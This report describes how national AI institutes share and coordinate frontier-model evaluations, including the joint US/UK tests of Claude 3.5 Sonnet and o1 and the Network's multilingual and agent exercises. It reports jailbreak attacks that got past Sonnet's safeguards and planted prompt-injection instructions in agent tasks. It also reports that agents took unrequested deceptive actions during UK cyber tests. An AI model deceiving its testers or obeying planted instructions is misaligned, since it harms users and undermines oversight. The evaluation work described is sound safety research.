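# Pooling AI model reviews among national institutes: joint testing and mutual recognition

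## National AI institutes and the ways they can share reviews

A national AI institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and advises its government about them. Most are called "AI safety institute" or something similar. They focus mainly on frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Since November 2024, nine countries and the European Union have had a network in which their institutes compare methods and have tested a few models together. Some proposals go further and would have one country accept another's results instead of producing its own, as regulators of medicines and aircraft already do in some cases.

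TIME reported that Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave two reasons for testing models itself: developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and only governments could run national security tests, which need very sensitive knowledge.

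Other governments followed, placing their institutes in different kinds of organisations. Japan's is in an agency for promoting information technology, South Korea's in an electronics research institute and Singapore's in a university centre, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington research centre. The American institute is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026).

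### The steps of a review

A review covers all the work of judging a model, from getting access to it to explaining what the results mean. Suppose a developer will release a new model in six weeks, and an institute wants to know how much the model could help an attacker break into computer systems.

The institute first needs access to the model. Britain does not require testing before release, so the developer has to agree. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* recounts that, before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised the British institute early access to their models. In July 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.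 Governments can disrupt these arrangements. In October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers to withhold unreleased models from the British and had then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Once access is settled, the evaluators choose their tests. The institutes' first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), starts with the purpose of the test and an exact definition of what it measures. For example, "good at hacking" is too loose a definition, but an evaluator can score whether a model finds and exploits a flaw in an unfamiliar web server without human help. The evaluators then go through existing tests and discard the unsuitable ones, such as those on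 which every strong model already scores near the top or whose answers may have leaked into training data.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) often uses "capture the flag" tasks to test cyber skills. The model works as an agent, with software tools and some help in handling errors, and has to find a "flag" in a target computer system. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's account of its first year of testing, notes that a model's performance can vary greatly between branches of cyber work. A low score in one branch is therefore poor evidence about the others. The institute also used question sets with automatic grading, probing by human experts, and trials that compare people working with the model against people using existing tools such as internet search.

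A model with a plain prompt and no tools will often do worse than the same model used by a determined attacker. Testers try to close that gap through elicitation. UK AISI's staff reworded prompts, adjusted settings, gave the model extra training on similar tasks, bypassed its safeguards and built software around it, for example to let it manage files or make repeated attempts. Scores come out too high if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so UK AISI kept separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Its staff still thought they had a long way to go before they could claim to match the most a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

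Then the tests run, and someone has to check them. A failed task can come from a faulty test environment as well as from a weak model, and the evaluators may have to read transcripts of the runs to find out which. How long all this takes depends on the depth of the inquiry. UK AISI described three tiers, which it called its ideal and still a work in progress:

- Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
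- Standard tests add hands-on elicitation and some expert probing, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests, for large jumps in capability or worrying earlier results, bring in full expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful abilities or defeat safeguards) and sometimes trials with human subjects. They can take several weeks.

An institute that had to go through all three in sequence could use up the six weeks in the example.

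The evaluators' judgement matters most in the next step, interpretation. Success on 40 per cent of the tasks means little until evaluators compare it with the success rate of human experts or earlier models and work out which real attacks the tasks resemble. UK AISI wanted to set in advance the capability levels that should trigger action, but had only begun to do so. It also considered the science too young for certification, meaning a confident assurance that a system is safe. A second country that wanted to rely on such a review would receive a measurement and an opinion about it, but no pass or fail result to adopt.

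The last step is the report. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members have agreed that it should describe each test separately, state what elicitation the testers did and give the uncertainty in the results. They have not settled how much to disclose. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the Canadian institute favours giving enough detail for readers to understand and trust a result. It would still withhold sensitive material such as cyber datasets, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In the example, a foreign reader might therefore see the score but not the tasks behind it.

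### The Network and its powers

The idea of joint testing dates from the founding of the institutes. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, several countries and the leading AI companies recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, according to the AI Safety Institute's early account of its approach to evaluations. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU went further in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. They proposed to share information about models and to exchange or jointly create evaluations "where appropriate", and declared an ambition to form a network.

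The founding members differed slightly from the signatories. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not become founding members, while Kenya had not signed but did. China had attended the Bletchley summit but was absent from the new group, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out. The ten members that met in San Francisco in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which chaired the group. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations". Jackson's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (2024) reports that they committed to work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Guidance meant shared approaches to interpreting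 test results, and inclusion meant helping more countries take part in the science.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The news service MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The ten members stayed the same, and Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The American account has a more national tone. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to further practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values"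 and counter authoritarian influence.

The work since then suggests a somewhat narrower programme. The joint guidance of July 2026 builds on a NIST draft about automated benchmarks and is intended for third-party evaluators, including firms new to the work. It leaves out the interpretation of results, which the members had put on their agenda in San Francisco. It also leaves out red-teaming and human trials and refers readers elsewhere for the special difficulties of testing agents, so it omits much of what the cyber review in the example requires. The members plan to address agents next.

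The Network is a technical forum and has never had the power to make a company hand over a model, delay a release or correct a fault. Most of its members' own institutes lack that power too. The exception is the European Union, represented by the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and the only member to which CSIS attributed a regulatory role. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that break the rules.

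That difference affects what each member can do with another's findings. If UK AISI learns from a foreign institute that a model is good at breaking into networks, it can warn ministers and talk to the developer. The AI Office might need the same finding as evidence against a company with good lawyers, so it would have more reason to insist on running its own test or seeing the full records of the foreign institute's test.

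### Four forms of sharing

Suppose the Canadian and Japanese institutes both want the cyber review of the new model, and both have access to it. Preparing the tasks takes a team four weeks, and running and checking them takes two more. If each institute works alone, they spend twelve team-weeks in total. (These figures are invented and leave out time spent on coordination.)

**Sharing tools and methods.** The Canadian institute writes the tasks and sends them to the Japanese institute with the code. Both institutes then run the full test and draw their own conclusions. The total falls to eight team-weeks because only one team does the preparation. Britain did something similar in May 2024, when it released Inspect, its software library for building and running evaluations, to testers everywhere, including foreign governments (UK government, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations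 platform*).

The two institutes can split the tests, with the Canadians taking the tasks on web servers and the Japanese taking those on encryption. Each team spends one week on its half, for a total of six team-weeks. The institutes finish sooner, or test more in the same time, and produce one joint review. Both halves are needed to assess the model's cyber abilities, since it can be strong in one branch of cyber work and weak in another.

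**Repeating the same test** means that both institutes run all the tasks to a common plan and compare their scores. This takes eight team-weeks, the same as sharing the tools, and it checks the measurement, which separate work does not. If the scores agree, both institutes can trust them more, although an error in the common tasks would affect both sets of scores. If the scores differ, one team may have made a mistake, or the result may depend on details of the set-up that neither team had thought important.

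If the Japanese institute accepts the Canadian institute's result, the Canadians prepare and run the test, and the Japanese use the finding without repeating it. The work takes six team-weeks, all of them Canadian, and the Japanese cyber team is free to do something else.

Splitting and repeating are both forms of joint testing, and the Network has organised joint tests. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and most of the other members contributed, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

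Mutual recognition is an agreement under which each party accepts specified results or decisions of the other in place of its own. Only acceptance involves that substitution. When institutes share tools or repeat a test, each still measures the model for itself. Splitting the testing comes closer, since the Japanese institute must take the Canadian half partly on trust, but it helped draw up the plan, can ask for the transcripts, and has promised nothing about the next model. For mutual recognition, the two governments would have to agree beforehand which kinds of result each will accept from the other and on what conditions, so it would not be enough for the Japanese institute to read one Canadian report and decide to accept it.

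Recent agreements stop short of mutual recognition of test results. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and to work on common standards "to enable recognition" (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The phrase refers to recognition of good security practices, and the announcement contains no promise by either country to accept the other's test results. A month later nine heads of state and government, without the United States, signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). They acknowledged that the Network can help make methods and results more comparable, and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. A country would need comparable results before it could sensibly accept foreign ones, but the signatories did not agree to accept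 any.

### More reviews, better reviews or neither

Arguments for sharing usually start from the institutes' limited resources. The Network's members list how to set priorities with limited money, people and time among their open questions. CSIS expected collaboration to bring economies of scale by removing duplicate research, but warned that it takes up staff time and that members could spread their resources thinly by attempting everything at once. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed a stricter test, under which the Network would favour work where collaboration achieves more than the sum of what the institutes could do separately.

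Sharing can improve reviews or increase review capacity, and it is easy to mistake one gain for the other. Review capacity is the number of reviews of a stated quality that institutes can complete in a given time. Repeating a test may improve a review without increasing that number. Accepting another institute's review may increase it, but only if the team this frees has another model to test and the skills to test it. In the example, accepting the Canadian review saves the Japanese cyber specialists some weeks. If no other developer gives them a model in those weeks, or if they spend the time checking the Canadian work closely enough to feel safe accepting it, Japan gains Canada's finding but the total number of reviews does not increase. The outcome is no better if both institutes depend on the same few outside experts to write the tasks and read the transcripts, because two governments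 can then cite a review that rests on one small group's judgement.

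## The joint US and UK tests before release

Before the Network existed, Britain and the United States agreed to test models together. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The UK government (2024) announced that the two countries' institutes would share information and exchange expert staff. Donelan told the UK Parliament that the institutes also meant to develop a shared approach to evaluations and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The partnership took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce.

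By the end of 2024, UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, the predecessor of CAISI) had published joint reports on two models they had tested before public release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released in December.

### How the institutes set up the tests

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a summary for general readers, describes the institutes' work as "separate but complementary tests". Each institute chose and ran its own tests, and the two discussed methods and what the results meant. They gave the developers their first findings before release. The public report on Sonnet came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model.

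In most tests the model worked as an agent, and both institutes used the same basic design. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model replied with its next action, and the software carried it out in an isolated virtual environment and added the result to the record. This cycle repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. US AISI also ran its cyber and software tests through Inspect, the British software library. Using Inspect saved work, but a weakness in the common design could have lowered the model's scores at both institutes.

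Before the main tests, staff adjusted their prompts on a separate set of tasks. The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so both institutes changed their agents to help it recover from errors. They ran the full set of tests again after further repairs. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) cautioned that a version of o1 better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests.

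The institutes did not say how many days they had to test each model, only that they had "a limited period of access". UK AISI wrote that it could not judge the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities because of time constraints. Both institutes also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the scores may understate what the models could do. They called the findings preliminary and told readers not to take them as a sign that either model was safe to release.

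The institutes divided the work like this:

| Domain | US AISI | UK AISI | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber (both models) | Cybench: 40 public challenges, ten attempts each | 47 challenges, 32 of them private, ten attempts each; expert probing for Sonnet only | Same kind of task, different tasks |
| Software and AI development (both models) | MLAgentBench: nine tasks, five attempts each for Sonnet and ten for o1 | Own collection of software, machine-learning and reasoning tasks | Slight |
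| Biology (both models) | LAB-Bench: five sets of multiple-choice questions | Findings withheld | None in public |
| Safeguards (Sonnet only) | Harmful requests from HarmBench, four attacks | HarmBench and two collections that UK AISI helped to develop | One attack and one source of requests in common |

Each institute ran its tests on older models too, so that readers could see whether the new one was an advance. For Sonnet, these reference models were the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in some of the American tests, o1-preview. For o1, the institutes added the upgraded Sonnet to the list. The main scores are now of historical interest, since developers have released much stronger models:

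| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Cybench | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| US: MLAgentBench | 57% | 48% or 46% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

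Where the table has two figures, the first is from the report's summary and the second is the different figure given in its detailed results.

### Cyber abilities

The Cybench challenges come from four professional-level hacking competitions. UK AISI took 15 of its challenges from a public competition, and its own staff and outside specialists wrote the other 32. Experts rated the difficulty of each one. A "technical non-expert" task suits someone like a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an "apprentice" task suits someone with one to three years in the profession. For the cyber scores in the table, both institutes counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

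Neither institute found a large advance in the upgraded Sonnet. On a single attempt it solved 26.5 per cent of the Cybench tasks on average, with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, while o1-preview solved 25.8 per cent. The standard error indicates how far the average might move with a different sample of tasks. US AISI and UK AISI concluded that the gap between Sonnet and the best reference models was smaller than the measurement error. In the UK tests, Sonnet scored slightly higher than its predecessor, but its lead at apprentice level, 36 per cent to 29, amounts to one extra task solved out of 14.

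Unlike Cybench, the British tests used mostly private tasks, so UK AISI could look for signs that answers to the public ones had leaked into training data. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks, which would be consistent with some leakage, but the institute thought the gap was too uncertain to change its conclusions.

UK AISI also had experts work alongside Sonnet on three tasks to find out how much human help it would need. The experts gave it hints or corrected it when it went off course, but it still failed all three. In one task it regularly found two of the three security flaws but could not exploit the last. In another it failed even after the experts had supplied the right strategy and part of the code. Tests like this help assess the risk from attackers who have some skill of their own, because an automated score does not distinguish a model that needs one hint from one that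 needs an expert to do most of the task.

When the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1, they got opposite results on whether it outperformed the upgraded Sonnet. On Cybench, which the American institute used, o1 solved 45 per cent of the tasks, with a standard error of 8 points, and Sonnet solved 35 per cent, with a standard error of 7.6. On the easier British tasks, Sonnet led by 90 per cent to 79. If one government had seen only the American result and another only the British, they might have disagreed about which model was better at hacking.

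Both conclusions would have been rash. The three Cybench tasks that only o1 solved were all about cryptography, and UK AISI found o1 to be within the margin of error of the best reference models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The order of the models may have depended on the choice of tasks, or on luck. Here UK AISI's work was a check on what a reader might conclude from the US institute's score, but not on the score's accuracy. To check the score, UK AISI would have had to run Cybench itself.

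For o1, US AISI also brought in specialists from two other US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. They read the transcripts with the institute's own experts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and where the models were strong or weak.

### Software and AI development

MLAgentBench is a public benchmark in which an agent has to make a machine-learning model more accurate or faster. A score of zero means no improvement on the starting point, and 100 per cent usually means matching the best human result on a public leaderboard. The British tasks ranged from repairing a faulty server to finding facts in a set of documents. UK AISI adapted just over half of its task groups from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and took most of its estimates of human working time from METR too. The British result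 therefore relied partly on the work of a group outside the participating institutes.

The two sets of tests barely overlapped. Only the British machine-learning tasks resembled the American ones, and the models almost always failed them, so the results could neither confirm nor contradict the scores on MLAgentBench. UK AISI added coverage of everyday programming and general reasoning. It acknowledged that in its Sonnet tests it had not run some tasks the intended number of times and might have counted technical breakdowns as failures by the model.

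The most informative check in this domain was US AISI's repeat of its own test. In December it ran MLAgentBench on the upgraded Sonnet again, as a reference model for o1. Sonnet scored 48.6 per cent, with a standard error of 6.1 points, compared with 57.3 per cent a month earlier, with a standard error of 7.3 points.

The change from nine tasks in November to eight in December does not account for the fall, since Sonnet's November average on the same eight tasks was about 58 per cent. The institute's use of a pre-release version in November is not a sufficient explanation either. The earlier Sonnet, which had been public since June and was the same version in both tests, fell even further on those eight tasks, from about 44 per cent to 30.

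The test conditions had changed, however. In November, each attempt ended after 60 messages and could last up to ten hours. In December, the limit was 100 messages or two hours of tool running time, whichever came first. The new limits may have lowered the scores, or the difference may be due to chance. If UK AISI had run the same benchmark in November under slightly different limits, the institutes might have noticed the problem before they published, though they would have had to give up some of the British coverage.

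### Biology

US AISI tested both models on about 1,170 questions from five of the eight parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical laboratory research. It let the models use software for analysing DNA and protein sequences on two of the parts, because the human experts in the comparison had used such tools. The upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on sequences and about as well on reading tables. It was clearly weaker on laboratory protocols, scientific figures and planning gene cloning.

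o1 matched the experts only on tables in the main test. US AISI then asked it each cloning question 20 times and took the most common answer, which brought it up to the experts' level there too. The institute also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the models had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. Most scores fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had helped the models. But many of o1's wrong answers missed by a single unit, and the automatic marking gave no credit for that.

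UK AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model. The two governments may have learned a good deal from having both sets of results, but the Canadian or Japanese institute would have had only the American results. These were less sensitive and less relevant to a third country trying to judge the danger, because LAB-Bench measures general research skills and US AISI had deliberately avoided questions about biological weapons.

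### Safeguards

The two institutes came closest to running the same test when they examined Sonnet's safeguards, the measures meant to make it refuse harmful requests. Both took requests from the same three categories of HarmBench, a public collection, and both tried an attack prompt that UK AISI had written to get around the earlier Sonnet's refusals. Neither institute adapted the prompt to the new model.

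Using one attack, UK AISI got the upgraded Sonnet to comply with 77.8 per cent of the HarmBench requests on the first attempt and 97.8 per cent within five. US AISI used the same attack and three others, and with each, at least half of the responses scored 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of helpfulness. Without an attack, 98 per cent of the responses had the lowest score.

The figures are not directly comparable, because the institutes graded different things. UK AISI asked only whether the response complied and gave relevant help, so a willing but inaccurate answer counted in full. Its staff re-read at least 80 responses that the automatic grader had marked as compliant and agreed with the grader more than 90 per cent of the time. US AISI's grader judged how complete and accurate an answer was. Staff had tuned it on 50 responses they had graded by hand, and the final version matched their score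 exactly in 32 cases and was usually only one point off in the others.

Even so, the joint work was most successful in testing safeguards. Two teams with separate graders both concluded that a determined person could get round them, and the American grades made it less likely that Sonnet's compliant answers were useless. Each team also ran tests of its own. UK AISI tested Sonnet as an agent on multi-step harmful tasks, and a simple attack raised its completion score from 5.8 per cent to 70.6 per cent. The institutes added that a developer has other ways to prevent misuse, so these results could not establish how dangerous the model was overall.

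The second joint review, of o1, covered less ground than the first because the institutes did not test the model's safeguards. They may have left these out because the version they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public model.

### Joint work since o1

Since the o1 report, the two institutes appear to have published no other joint report on a named model that they tested before its release. In about January 2026, Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* still listed the tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the only detailed evaluations that UK AISI had published. By then, UK AISI had also published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which uses two years of the institute's own testing to describe general trends in AI capabilities. Such a report is useful to a minister, but another institute cannot use it in place of a review of a particular model.

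During 2025 Britain expanded its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI under wider agreements between the companies and the government, and began a research partnership with Google DeepMind, according to UK AISI. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft made agreements with both institutes in May 2026. The company would develop better methods for adversarial testing with CAISI, including shared datasets and procedures, and would work with UK AISI to study dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how conversational systems affect users in sensitive situations. Because the subjects partly differ, the two institutes may cover more between them, but each has its own agreement with Microsoft, and the announcement does not commit them to a joint review.

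UK AISI and CAISI published another joint review in July 2026, of a model that was already public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared one week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and a few days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. Donelan and Raimondo had promised this kind of exercise in 2024.

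The institutes used two tests. In ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, the model has to turn 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, but it never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The strongest American models got to between step 28 and step 29 on average.

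A week is quick for a review that includes a simulated network attack. Two institutes may well have finished it sooner than one would have, but the report does not show whether they did. In 2024 the institutes stated which of them ran each test, but the Kimi K3 results are all credited to "UK AISI / CAISI", so an outside reader cannot tell whether both teams ran the network attack, one ran it and the other read the transcripts, or one did nearly everything. Adding a second institute also did not remove the limits set by how Moonshot hosted the model. The institutes explained that the hosting restricted them to a selection of tests, and that their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability rested on ExploitBench alone.

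Britain has reported alone on unreleased models. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that during cyber tests, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken deceptive actions that nobody had asked for. The British AI minister told The Indian Express that the institute had tested versions not available to the public. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work.

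A pause like that is a good argument for having a second institute, which could keep testing while the first repairs its systems. CAISI may have kept testing during this one, but the public cannot tell. In August members of Congress began to ask why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and by November it had still not resumed, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some of its work still reaches the public through partners. In October Scale AI announced a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale described how about 30 models had performed but withheld the questions so that developers could not train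 their models on them.

The two governments still cooperate in private, despite Washington's short-lived request that American developers withhold new models from the British. In October the British minister confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute was working with the American government and the developers to assess them. If the American and British institutes are dividing or repeating those tests, they can benefit from each other's results. The other members of the Network cannot benefit from them until someone publishes or shares them.

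## The network's three joint testing exercises

The Network has published reports on three joint testing exercises, which its members carried out between October 2024 and July 2025. More countries took part than in the British and American reviews, but with the more modest aim of learning how to test together. The institutes tested models that were already available, so no release depended on the results. The reports on all three exercises put lessons about method ahead of findings about the models.

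### The pilot of late 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B so that the Network would have results to discuss at its first meeting, in San Francisco. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls the exercise a proof of concept.

The three teams chose public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU compares a model's performance in fourteen languages. The institutes knew the first two were probably too easy for strong models, but they cared more about the process than the scores. Their specialists met every week, and each team kept a record of its settings.

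On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The model still scored 96.4 per cent in the American test, 94.8 per cent in the British one and 89.9 per cent in Singapore's. The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the way their software extracted the final answer from each response. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

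Nobody could have spotted this problem from Singapore's score alone, since 89.9 per cent was plausible. It emerged because two other teams had run the same test, and the teams could explain it because they all shared their code. If Britain and the United States had agreed beforehand to accept Singapore's result, they would have accepted an error of about six points.

The scores on SQuAD2.0 differed because the teams prompted the model differently. The American team told the model to reason step by step, gave it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving the prompt. The British and Singaporean teams gave only basic instructions, though Singapore added four examples. The model's F1 score, which falls if an answer leaves out part of the correct text or adds extra words, was 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one.

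The Americans had put more effort into elicitation. No team had made a mistake, and correcting the code could not settle how much effort was appropriate. The members concluded that the right amount depends on the purpose of the test. They also learned more about the model from a range of scores across different prompting strategies than from any single score.

Only the American team ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. But the team had given the model examples of reasoning in English even when the question was in another language, and the members thought native speakers could help make the comparison fairer. They also discussed registering their methods before a test and agreeing on how to report negative results.

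### Ten languages, early 2025

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, and the Network presented a summary in Paris in February 2025. The members wanted to know whether results change with the language of the prompt and how well automated judges compare with human reviewers, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). An automated judge is a language model that marks another model's responses. Evaluators often depend on these judges because large tests produce more text than an institute's staff can easily read.

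The members tested the safeguards of two models that anyone could download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (27B). They took questions from three existing collections, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). The translated set had about 6,000 prompts. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

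Singapore worked out the method with the other members, ran the tests in all ten languages and had an automated judge mark the responses. The institutes then reviewed the responses in the languages their experts knew. Kenya reviewed Kiswahili, for example, and Canada reviewed Cantonese and Farsi. Australia and Japan also repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests to see whether a different computing environment would change the results. The human reviewers covered a single run in each language, and some languages had few reviewers.

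The judge's marks suggested that the models behaved much the same in most languages, apart from outliers in categories such as privacy. Human reviewers found errors in those marks, and the Network's summary highlighted Telugu and Farsi, which have less training data. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites the full report's finding that the judge disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of responses in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu (15.0 per cent).

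A shortage of training data cannot be the whole explanation, because developers have far more text in Japanese than in Telugu. Some responses were also hard to classify. In Kiswahili, the models sometimes added a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions. The members had written detailed marking guides and discussed the criteria at length, but reviewers could still disagree about a response, even within one language.

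An institute that relied only on the automated marks might therefore have concluded that the safeguards worked about equally well in every language. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), advises evaluators to check the judge model before relying on it, by trying other judge models and changing the wording and language of the judge's instructions.

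Britain also led cyber tests in the exercise. UK AISI tested Mistral Large on Cybench, the 40 hacking challenges that the American institute had used to test Sonnet and o1, and on a benchmark France developed for internal use. It agreed the settings with the other members in advance and made ten attempts at each task. The Network's figure of over 130,000 cyber prompts refers to the French benchmark, which has 13,000 prompts. Japan and South Korea translated cyber tasks to see whether the model's hacking ability depended on the language. Experts in several countries then used Britain's Inspect software to read the transcripts.

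The members thought this arrangement had saved time compared with the pilot, because nobody had to reconcile different settings afterwards. But it removed the check that had exposed Singapore's faulty GSM8K score, so the other members could find a fault in the set-up only by reading the transcripts closely.

### Agents, July 2025

Nine of the ten members, all except the United States, took part in an exercise on AI agents in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest that the Network's members had run. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the cyber tests.

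For fraud and leaks, the members prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages. They dropped Cantonese and Malay from the earlier list and added Hindi. The agent could use simulated tools, for example to search files or send messages. In some tasks the user openly asked for something harmful, such as help finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others the request was innocent, but a file or website contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or private data to someone else. The agent had to disregard that instruction without refusing the user's request. The remaining tasks were ordinary requests that an agent could easily handle in an unsafe way. In one, the user asked the agent to post a set of tweets that included a password.

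The members adapted most of the tasks from public benchmarks. Kenya wrote ten new ones on phishing, impersonation and other fraud, together with the tools they required. The institutes then translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, which was harder than translating questions for a chatbot. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool's code, the agent's search for that person failed.

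Singapore ran the tests on its own platform, Moonshot, and sent the results to the other institutes with instructions for marking them. It kept the automated judges' verdicts on a separate sheet so they would not influence the human annotators. France also tried the test on a different model and with different instructions for the judge, and South Korea ran it with models of several sizes.

The report does not name the models, so another institute could not use the results in a review of either one. The larger agent, whose developer does not release its weights, passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the smaller open-weight one passed 23 per cent. In the earlier exercise with chatbot questions, pass rates had reached about 99 per cent in some categories. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison only weakly suggests that agents are harder to make safe. Each figure comes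 from a single run, in which two percentage points amount to about three tasks.

An agent could fail a test because it lacked skill rather than because it was dangerous. In English, the agents failed about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. In Farsi, lack of skill could make an agent look safer than it was. The Canadian team, which marked the Farsi results, noticed that agents often began a harmful task but could not work the tools needed to finish it. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

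One of the Kenyan tasks asked the agent to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan telephone company, and direct a customer to a fake site to change the PIN for a payment account. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. Kenya's institute wrote the task, Canada's translated it into Telugu and marked the responses, and Singapore's ran the test. This is only one task, but a single institute probably wouldn't have found the problem alone.

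The members tried two automated judges this time, a large closed model and a smaller open one whose developer claims support only for English. The table shows how often each judge's pass or fail verdict differed from the human one, according to the teams that handled each language. Each pair lists the larger judge's figure first.

| Language | Fraud | Leaks of sensitive information |
|---|---|---|
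| English | 12% / 16% | 20% / 34% |
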